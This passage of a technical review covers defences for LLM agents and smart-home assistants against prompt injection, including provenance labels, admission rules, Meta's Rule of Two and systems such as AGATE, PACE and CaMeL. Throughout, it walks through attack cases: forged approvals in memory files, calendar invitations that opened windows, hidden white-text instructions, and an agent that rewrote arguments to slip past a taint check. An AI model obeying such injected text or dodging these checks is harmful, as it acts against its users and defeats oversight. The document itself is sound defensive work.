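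The attack writers then rewrote their attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS, and the success rate rose to 5.9%. The increase came mostly from misleading messages passed between agents, whose success rate rose from 2.5% to 15%. The researchers tested only one rewritten version of each attack, so a persistent attacker could probably do better.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) keeps approval separate from the origin of data. An approval counts only if it comes from the harness's approval dialogue or the operator's rules. It applies to the exact arguments that the user approved and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. This deals with payloads that claim the user has already agreed. In one scenario, a memory file falsely stated that the user had approved all future refunds. AGATE refused the refund when the operator hadn't authorised any tools in advance.

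AGATE tracks data by storing fragments of the text that the agent reads and looking for them in later tool calls. This method failed in a test with a simulated mailbox. AGATE blocked a call because its arguments matched text from an untrusted source, but the agent rewrote the arguments, and a later call to permanently delete emails went through. The matching also stopped legitimate work. Of eight denials in harmless file tasks, five happened because the agent was reusing text as it was meant to, and two because file names happened to match. The 6 of 11 scenarios in the table are those with at least one denial. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the tasks failed as a result, and they didn't measure how much AGATE slows down an agent.

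PACE turns the user's request into a permission limited to particular actions, resources and amounts. Just before a call, it checks the call's effects against this permission and traces whether untrusted or secret data influenced an argument. On the eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. In a separate test of 30 cases, an automated attacker searched for new payloads. It succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for PACE's attack success rate still reaches 11.4%.

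PACE's proofs cover a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can reinstate a call that the data-flow check has blocked, if the permission covers it. This keeps the agent useful, but the proof that untrusted data can't reach a harmful call therefore doesn't apply to the measured results.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) requires each program that handles a piece of data to sign what it received, what it passed on and which fields it changed. Zheng and Yang ran 2,560 simulated attacks based on 32 kinds of fault, such as a lost label or a reused permit. None caused a harmful action, compared with 65.6% for the best of the incomplete systems they tested. All 700 harmless tasks finished without human help.

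Zheng and Yang tested CONTINUITY without a language model, feeding faulty data directly into the software to see whether it enforced its own rules. They founded the security company ZAST.AI and wrote both the software and the list of faults. The tests are a good check of the program, but they don't show how many real attacks it would stop.

All the results for these four systems come from their designers, and no independent team appears to have repeated them. The older work is only slightly better established. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists CaMeL as peer-reviewed and FIDES as an unreviewed preprint. The survey found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from a source to an action.

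### When taint reaches everything

An assistant that reads strangers' emails will soon have untrusted text in its prompt. If the harness then blocks every important action, the user will turn off the protection.

Variables and narrow questions are the main remedies. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that estimates which messages influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. The estimate has to correctly identify whether the stranger's email influenced the original answer.

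Kolluri and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the planner information about the labels. Their agent, Prudentia, is told which actions a tainted prompt would rule out and must justify opening a variable. They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without asking for human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asks before every consequential action completed 24.3%. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, while FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

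Labels can reduce the number of confirmation questions, because the harness needs to ask only about calls that fail a check. Across the tasks that the agents completed, approvals fell from 48.2 to 32.4 with simple labels and to 18.8 with FIDES, assuming that calls which pass the check need no approval. The model can still misunderstand the user, so a developer may want a confirmation before a large payment even if every argument has high integrity.

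Hiding text also leaves a small leak, because an attacker can infer information from the agent's choice of tools, such as whether it called the calendar after reading a certain email. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers only data that moves directly from a source into a tool call. Preventing these inferences too would rule out almost every visible action after the agent has read anything private.

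### When a summary loses its label

An assistant's memory may save a line from an invitation, such as "The user likes the windows open in the afternoon", without its label.

Zheng and Yang express the problem formally. Suppose $E$ and $E'$ contain the same sentence, but one comes from the user and the other from a stranger. If a component $q$ drops the author, then

$$q(E) = q(E') \quad \text{although} \quad D(E) \neq D(E')$$

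where $D$ is the decision the harness should make. The next component can't tell the two apart, so it has to refuse both or risk accepting the stranger's. CONTINUITY refuses whenever the evidence is missing. For a household, a milder default would be to give unlabelled text low integrity. The assistant could then still mention the preference but not open a window because of it.

A document also has to keep its label when it leaves the assistant. In Måløy's Word worm, a colleague's report carried text from an outside market analysis. A label from the first user's assistant would help the second user only if Word stored it in the file and the second user's assistant could verify it. A signature helps with verification, but it shows only which component issued the label. If that component wrongly recorded the market analysis as the colleague's own work, the false label would still have a valid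 signature.

### "Do what the email says"

Labels cause the most trouble when the user wants the assistant to follow someone else's instructions. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES failed many of these by design, because reading the file marks the prompt as untrusted, which blocks the payment. The right action depends on what the agent reads in about 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

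This problem is more prominent on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks, according to *StepGuard* (2026), are longer and include helpful instructions from third parties. In the PACE team's tests, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with two models and under 4% with the third. PACE completed 61% to 74%, close to the undefended agents. However, in a separate test on a selection of cases, PACE reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed from 66.7% to 33.3%, so its effect on task completion may vary a lot with the kind of task.

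Prudentia reduces the number of approvals by letting the user endorse an item. If Anna's email lists ten things to do, the user would have to approve ten actions without endorsement. If he endorses the email, the harness raises its integrity, and the assistant can work through the list after asking him once. The label shows that the email came from Anna's company, and the endorsement doesn't cover a similar list from a stranger.

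Endorsement is safe only if the user sees everything they endorse. An email might hide an extra item in white text on a white background, and a reply might include a supplier's instructions at the bottom. The harness should therefore show the user the exact text the model will read, and treat only that text as endorsed.

CONTINUITY offers a narrower form of permission for single values. A trusted component can release one amount from an invoice for use in one payment if the amount is within a set range, such as 1 to 20,000 cents in the payment example. An attacker who controls the invoice could still overcharge the user, but only up to the limit.

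### Verified senders with bad intentions

A provenance label cannot establish what a sender intends. Anna's email passes its checks even if someone has stolen her password or Anna herself wants to cause trouble. In the calendar study, the possible attackers included a spouse, a boss and a colleague, all of whom could send genuine messages.

The harness can limit what each sender may do. Costa and colleagues describe a form of integrity label that records everyone who could have contributed to a value. When the assistant combines $x$ and $y$, the set of writers grows:

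$$W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y)$$

A policy can then list whose content may influence each action. For instance, Anna may move a meeting, but only household members may influence what the assistant does with the windows. A thief with her password could make the user miss the budget meeting but couldn't open a window for a burglar.

The check on who may read data still applies when the sender is genuine. A message from Anna's account can't make the assistant send a private file to an outside address unless the user has endorsed the message or the policy allows her to choose recipients. The check gives no protection if Anna is already allowed to read the file, just as a suspicious spouse can read a shared calendar with or without an assistant.

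### False answers without a tool call

Gibney's invoice email made a summariser report the wrong amount without using any tool, so a check on tool calls would have had nothing to block. A quarantined model is vulnerable too, because it reads the whole email. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes such a model return an empty summary. By default, FIDES treats an answer to the user as harmless, but the harness can apply a policy before it shows the answer.

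Labels can at least show the user where an answer came from. If the briefing includes an amount from an unknown sender's email, the harness can mark the amount as coming from an unknown sender and keep it apart from the user's own entries. The harness can also take simple facts directly from the record. In SafeBreach's notification attacks, Gemini attributed a false message to the user's manager. If the harness had taken the sender's name from a label instead of the model's output, Gemini would have announced the real sender.

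The user still has to notice the mark and decide whether it matters. On a screen, the harness can show the sender's address next to each claim. In a spoken briefing, few users would want to hear where every appointment came from, so the assistant might name the source only for items from people the user doesn't know.

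## Admission rules for the prompt

A check on tool calls lets the model read a stranger's text and then examines what the model proposes to do. The harness can also use an item's label earlier, before the model has read anything. An admission rule is a rule that the harness enforces outside the model to decide whether an item enters the prompt, in what form and with what consequences. It depends on the item's label $\ell(x)$, the user's request $u$ and the set of available tools $T$:

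$$A(\ell(x), u, T) = (f, T'), \qquad T' \subseteq T$$

Here $f$ is the form in which the item enters the prompt, and $T'$ contains the tools that remain available afterwards. The rule has four outcomes:

1. Exclude the item.
2. Admit only typed values, such as times and temperatures. A program reads them from fixed fields and rejects anything of another type.
3. Admit an extract. A quarantined model reads the text and fills in a fixed form, and the harness passes on the form if every entry is valid.
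4. Admit the full text and withdraw the tools that its author may not influence. If the user wrote the text himself, there is nothing to withdraw.

Only the last outcome costs the assistant any tools. In pseudocode, the rule might look like this:

```text
function admit(item, request, tools):
    label = label_store.find(item)
    if label is missing:
        return nothing, tools

    withdrawn = tools that label.author may not influence
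    if withdrawn is empty:
        return full_text(item), tools

    needed = fields that the request needs from this kind of item
    if every needed field has a fixed type:
        return checked_values(item, needed), tools
    if a fixed form covers the needed fields:
        return checked_form(quarantined_model(item, form)), tools
    if the user asked for the text of this item:
        return full_text(item), tools minus withdrawn

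    return nothing, tools
```

The harness chooses which fields a request needs before it opens the item, so the item's text can't influence the choice. A developer could list the fields for common requests in a table. Finding a free hour, for example, needs only start and end times. The two "checked" functions return nothing if a value has the wrong type or is outside its permitted range.

An item without a label is excluded from the prompt, which is the strictest treatment. The assistant therefore gets no data from a device whose software supplies no labels until somebody classifies the device. A household that finds this too strict could instead treat unlabeled items as low integrity by default.

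### The morning briefing under these rules

The user in the earlier example asked his assistant to brief him on the day and get the house ready. The rules could treat his five items as follows:

| Item | Outcome | Attack it stops | Function it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist appointment | Full text, no tools withdrawn | None, since the user wrote it | None |
| "Project catch-up" | Typed values: 14:00, unanswered, unknown sender. Title and description excluded | Orders in the title or description | The assistant can't say what the meeting is about |
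| Anna's email | Extract: which meeting, its new time, whether he should bring something | Orders from a thief with her password, or in text she quotes | He hears that he should bring something, but not what |
| Forecast and wind alert | Typed values: temperature, start of the gusts, severity from a fixed list | Orders in the alert's free text | The advice to secure loose objects |
| Device states | Typed values, with names from a list the household has approved | Orders in a device's default name | A new device appears as a number until someone names it |

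The data in the prompt then looks like this:

```text
09:00 Dentist, High Street
14:00 Invitation, unanswered, unknown sender
Budget meeting: new time 11:00; bring something: yes
Temperature: 6; gusts from: 12:00; severity: moderate
Hall Thermostat: 17; Bedroom Window: open; Kitchen Blind: closed
```

The assistant can still close the bedroom window, because the gusts and the window's state are enough to justify it. It keeps all its tools because the prompt contains no sentences written by outsiders.

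If the user asks what the "Project catch-up" is about, the harness can show them the invitation on the screen without passing it to the model. If they want the assistant to discuss it, the harness adds the full text to the prompt and disables the tools for sending email and controlling the house.

### How much typed values preserve

A start time in five-minute steps has 288 possible values a day, and a temperature in whole degrees from −50 to 50 has 101:

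$$\log_2 288 \approx 8.2 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2 101 \approx 6.7 \text{ bits}$$

Typed values have no room for a sentence, but this protection depends on the program that checks the type. A "location" field that accepts any text is not a typed value, even though it has its own place in the calendar's database. Typed values also don't protect against forged readings.

*SMH-Bench* (2026) suggests how much a home assistant can do with such values. Its simulator describes devices by type, room and attributes such as brightness or mode, and rejects commands with an invalid type, range or option. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% of 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices. It completed 94% of simple commands but only 64% of tasks that involved setting up an automation. Some tasks also supplied earlier conversation or saved preferences as text. None of the seven task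 categories involves an attacker, so the benchmark measures usefulness on home data, not security.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build an agent:

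| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text in the data can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each item and returns a restricted answer, and the harness combines the answers | Change the answer for its own item |
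| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only as variables that a quarantined model fills | Change what a variable contains |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models (as in CaMeL) | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request once it has led to an action | Reach the model through the action's result |

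Context minimisation mainly guards against payloads in the request itself, for example when a user has pasted an attacker's text.

Map-reduce would suit a daily email digest. If one model call reads the whole inbox, a stranger's email can alter the summary of another email. With one call per email, it can alter only its own summary. The assistant then can't tell that two emails are related unless the form each call fills in has a field for that. The form also needs tight limits. In another of the paper's examples, a quarantined model turns outside documentation into a list of functions with names of at most 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive that format, but a short one, such as a request to open the windows, would still fit.

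### The email and calendar assistant

In one of the paper's case studies, an assistant finds information in a user's email and calendar and acts on it. The attacker can send emails and invitations, and wants to steal data, send messages in the user's name or hide messages from the user. One sample request is to use the user's recent emails to reply to an email with the information its sender wants, and that sender could be the attacker.

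User confirmation means that the user reviews the reply before it goes out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful user might miss private data that the model has encoded in non-printing characters. They also advise against skipping confirmation for messages to the user's colleagues, because an attacker could use such a message to ask a colleague to approve something or ignore a security alert.

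If the assistant plans in advance, it commits to reading the email, searching recent mail and replying to the sender. The payload can't add a step that deletes emails, but it can influence the search and the text of the reply, which the assistant then sends to the attacker as planned.

In the dual-LLM version, a quarantined model drafts the reply and the main model sends it without reading it. The attacker therefore can't influence the main model, but the draft may contain any private data that the quarantined model received.

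None of the three designs fully protects this request. The harness could narrow the leak by keeping the attacker's email separate from the user's mailbox. One quarantined model would read only the email and select on a form the kind of fact the sender wants, such as an address or a delivery date. A second model, which never sees the attacker's wording, would look up that fact. The attacker could still ask for something he shouldn't have, but the user would see a plain question about whether to send the user's address.

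Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that planning in advance will do little to limit what this assistant can do, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. AgentDojo's office tasks support this, since few of them require actions that depend on what the agent reads. A request to get the house ready is an exception, because whether a window needs closing depends on the weather.

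Their booking assistant comes closest to a plain admission rule. It cannot read event descriptions when it looks for free time in a calendar. Taken literally, this rule excludes only descriptions, so it would have stopped Miggo's attack, which used a description, but not the attacks by Nassi and colleagues, which used titles. A rule that admits only listed fields (start, end, busy or free) is safer than a list of exclusions.

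The paper's argument rests on ten worked cases rather than attack tests. CaMeL and FIDES implement related designs, and their AgentDojo results cover simulated email and calendars. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models and recommend agents for specific applications. Since Gemini and Siri AI are general-purpose products, an admission rule based on the request is a compromise that narrows the assistant for one request at a time.

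### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit for a whole session. An agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 when the agent has the property and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is

$$a + b + c \le 2$$

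An agent that needs all three properties in one session must work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule builds on Willison's combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Because property C includes any change of state, the rule also covers actions such as opening a window in a smart home.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which an attacker tries to hijack through a spam email. The developer can remove any one of the three properties. To remove A, the developer lets Email-Bot read only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. To remove B, the developer runs it in a test environment with no private data. To remove C, the developer lets it write only to trusted recipients or has a person check each draft.

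The morning briefing has all three properties because it combines a stranger's invitation, a private calendar, and tools for sending email and operating windows. Admitting only typed values from the invitation can remove property A. A list of trusted senders is weaker, since a friend's email may quote a stranger. For a coding agent, Meta suggests filtering by author lineage, meaning everyone who contributed to a piece of data, and letting people review what the filter wrongly blocks.

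Developers may find it hard to count the properties correctly. In EchoLeak, Copilot sent data out through an image in its answer, without any tool for sending messages. To guard against such leaks, the travel assistant in Meta's example may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, and none that it has composed itself. In a home, an agent that reads strangers' text and controls a heater, but has no access to private data, satisfies the rule unless the developer counts the heater as a sensitive system.

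Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent false statements in an answer, and that users may approve an action without checking it. Meta's examples are all hypothetical and include no measurements, such as success rates for real email, calendars or homes.

### When the user's own rule drops out

A harness that keeps every stranger's command out of the prompt can still fail if it loses the user's own instructions. For example, a user might begin a long conversation by saying that no window may open while he is out. As emails and forecasts accumulate, the harness runs short of space and cuts or summarises the oldest messages, including that one. Home Assistant keeps 20 messages per conversation by default and drops older ones, according to *Ollama*, its guide to running models on a home computer. The user would do better to put his rule in the agent's standing instructions, which are a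 separate setting.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this kind of loss. An attacker can cause it by adding text that takes up space, even if the text contains no commands. A policy can disappear, or a summary can weaken it, for example by turning "delete only after verification" into "clean up when appropriate". The policy can also survive word for word but apply to the wrong object.

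The paper proposes an assembler, the part of the harness that builds the prompt, which works in six steps:

1. It gives each piece of context a type based on its recorded origin, such as trusted policy, trusted state or untrusted document. The paper calls this typed provenance. A document that claims to be a policy remains an untrusted document.
2. It collects every trusted policy that could apply to any action available for the request, and refers to objects by fixed identifiers instead of phrases like "this window".
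3. It places these policies in a space reserved for them. If they don't fit, it refuses to carry on as normal. It can split the task, ask for more space or block external actions, but it may not shorten a policy.
4. It fits emails, documents and tool results into a separate space, where it may cut and summarise.
5. It writes a manifest that records which policies applied, which of them the model saw, how much space each part used and whether the assembler refused.
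6. After the model proposes an action, a program checks it against the original policies.

Because the budgets are separate, a long email cannot push out a policy or cause a refusal. Only the trusted policies can fill the space reserved for them.

To measure how policies get lost, Santos-Grueiro replayed 1,672 moments from customer-service tasks in AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and 324 from coding sessions in the agent OpenHands. The replay varied the pressure on the prompt:

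$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens of data competing for space}}{\text{tokens of space available for data}}$$

The table gives the share of cases in which the policy survived:

| Harness and how it saves space | Where the policy was | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected system text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Early in the conversation | 15% | 0% | 0% |
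| AutoGen, keeps start and end | Early in the conversation | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| OpenHands, drops old parts | Protected system text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops old parts | Early in the conversation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the original recordings, $\rho$ never exceeded 0.113, so no session came close to filling its space. The replay shows what happens when space is short, but it doesn't measure how often real agents run short of space.

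A second test had 48 cases in which space for the policies was tight. A harness that copied the applicable policies into the prompt proceeded with an incomplete set in 25 cases. When it first checked whether the policies fit, it refused in all 25. The full assembler also never proceeded with an incomplete set, but it refused in 27 to 31 cases, depending on how compactly it wrote the policies. Santos-Grueiro therefore claims no measured advantage for the assembler over the simple check.

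The policy was missing or damaged in 20 of 90 runs with five models, and no model proposed an unsafe action in those 20. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe proposals extends up to 16.8%. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the policy in every run. In less tightly controlled runs, models from three families did disclose documents when the policy was missing.

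The paper gives good reason to reserve prompt space for policies and check that they fit, but it doesn't test whether the assembler would stop a malicious calendar invitation. It excludes prompt injection and memory poisoning, and its main replays contain no calendar or smart-home data.

### When a session may regain its tools

Withdrawing the window tool for one turn would not have stopped the 2025 calendar attack, because the window opened a turn later, when the user typed "thanks". Let $T_i$ be the tools available in turn $i$, and $K(x_i)$ the tools that the author of the newly admitted text $x_i$ may not influence. Then

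$$T_{i+1} = T_i \setminus K(x_i)$$

The set of tools available to the assistant can only shrink during a session. Deleting the calendar invitation doesn't restore the removed tools, because the assistant's own answers may repeat parts of the invitation.

Under Meta's rule, an agent can regain its tools by starting a new session with an empty context. The harness could do this automatically when the user gives a command that makes sense on its own. "Close the bedroom window" would go to a new session that contains only that sentence and the device states. "Do the same upstairs" would fail, because the new session wouldn't contain the earlier command that "the same" refers to. The harness could carry over typed values from the old session, but not a summary by a model that had read a stranger's text.

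Meta also allows a one-way switch in an agent's capabilities within a session. An agent might first search the web without access to private data, then open internal systems with its ability to communicate disabled. In a home, the harness would also have to disable the agent's control of windows and heating, since the web pages are still in the context.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) extends such limits to agents that save their state or start helper agents. A restored session gets only the permissions that both its saved state and the current rules allow, so reopening an old session can't bring back access to a door lock that the user has since revoked. Messages between agents keep their labels, so an agent can't remove a text's labels by passing it to a helper. Permission to send private data to someone doesn't raise the data's integrity. In Zhang's own tests, the software recorded no unauthorised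 effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119, but Zhang presents these results as descriptions of one configuration.

### What the assistant may remember

The tools the harness withdraws should include those that write to long-term memory, schedule tasks and edit skill files. This rule would have covered both the false name and the daily task that SafeBreach's notification attacks left behind.

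A cautious harness would save something the user says about himself only after showing him the exact sentence. It would save only typed values from other people's items, such as a meeting's new time, along with the source's label and an expiry date. When a later session retrieves an entry, the harness would apply the admission rule to it as it would to any other item. Otherwise, a stranger's sentence that had been saved to memory by mistake would return as trusted text.

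This rule makes the assistant remember less. For example, it would not remember from Anna's emails that she prefers to meet in the morning unless the user confirmed it. For most such facts the loss is small, and the user can tell the assistant directly.

### Home Assistant's list of exposed entities

Some products already have controls that work as admission rules. Google Calendar's known-senders option and Microsoft's setting for external mail exclude items by sender. Home Assistant filters devices with a list of exposed entities. Its *Exposing entities to Assist* says the list is meant to prevent voice commands from inadvertently operating sensitive devices such as locks and garage doors.

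The list can let the assistant read a device's state without letting it control the device. Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024) suggests exposing the sensor that detects whether a door is closed, but not the lock. The assistant can then say whether the door is closed, but no payload can make it operate the lock directly. For a single device, this protects better than any filter for injected instructions.

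But the list is the same whatever the prompt contains. The assistant can still control an exposed window while it reads a stranger's invitation. A script can also bypass the list, because the model receives it as a tool. If a household exposes a script that locks up for the night and unlocks in the morning, the model can operate the lock through it. An administrator can also give an agent a wider set of tools that covers everything in Home Assistant, although these tools don't work through voice satellites, the small devices that listen in each room.

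A household could build stricter rules from Home Assistant's existing features. Its "AI tasks" let an automation pass text to a model and get back data in a user-defined structure. These tasks have no access to the assistant's tools, so they can serve as quarantined models. For example, an automation could pass on an email and receive only a time and a yes or no. Home Assistant also suggests setting up one agent without tools for conversation and another for controlling the house, on the grounds that small models struggle to do both. The agent without tools would also be safer for reading a stranger's email.

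### Objections

Such lists need upkeep. *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* describes a script that cut one user's exposed entities from 397 to 94. He wrote it because he found no tool for managing them in bulk. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood calls it tedious to keep the list correct for more than 1,100 entities.

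It isn't clear what the list contains at the start. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* states that nothing is exposed until the user chooses it. But in *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, a user with over 6,000 entities complains that each new device exposes all of its entities automatically. Linwood expected neither of two door locks to be on the list but found one there. These posts may describe older versions or particular settings, but a household shouldn't assume that its locks are off the list without checking.

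Rules for whole classes of items take less work than rules for single items. A household could decide once that strangers may not influence locks, and the rule would already cover any lock added later. A short list of entities in the prompt also makes the assistant faster and cheaper to run. Home Assistant recommends exposing only the entities people will use by voice, and fewer than 25 for models that run at home, but does not mention security as a reason.

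The loss of usefulness is harder to judge, because none of the works discussed here compares a complete morning briefing with and without admission rules. Users may accept "an invitation from an unknown sender at 14:00" but lose patience with an assistant that tells them to bring something but can't say what. A developer could add a list of common objects, such as a document or a laptop, to the form for Anna's email. Each extra field makes the assistant more useful, but also gives a thief who has her password slightly more influence.

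Some tasks, such as summarizing a newsletter or helping a user with a letter from his landlord, require the model to read the full text because no form can hold everything it needs. The harness can admit the text and withdraw the risky tools, which protects the house and the mailbox, but the summary may still be wrong, as in Gibney's invoice test. If the user wants the assistant to answer the landlord, it needs the full text and a tool for sending email in the same task, so he has to approve the reply.

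Admission rules also can't detect a danger that appears only in a call's final arguments. When the user asks for a warmer bathroom, the harness is right to leave the heating tool available and to admit a temperature reading of the correct type. But it can't check whether the model will set the thermostat to 22 or 35 degrees until the model proposes the call. Similarly, if there are two people called Anna, it can't check whether an email is addressed to the right one until the model proposes sending it. The harness therefore still needs to enforce a limit on the thermostat and check the recipient immediately before it acts.
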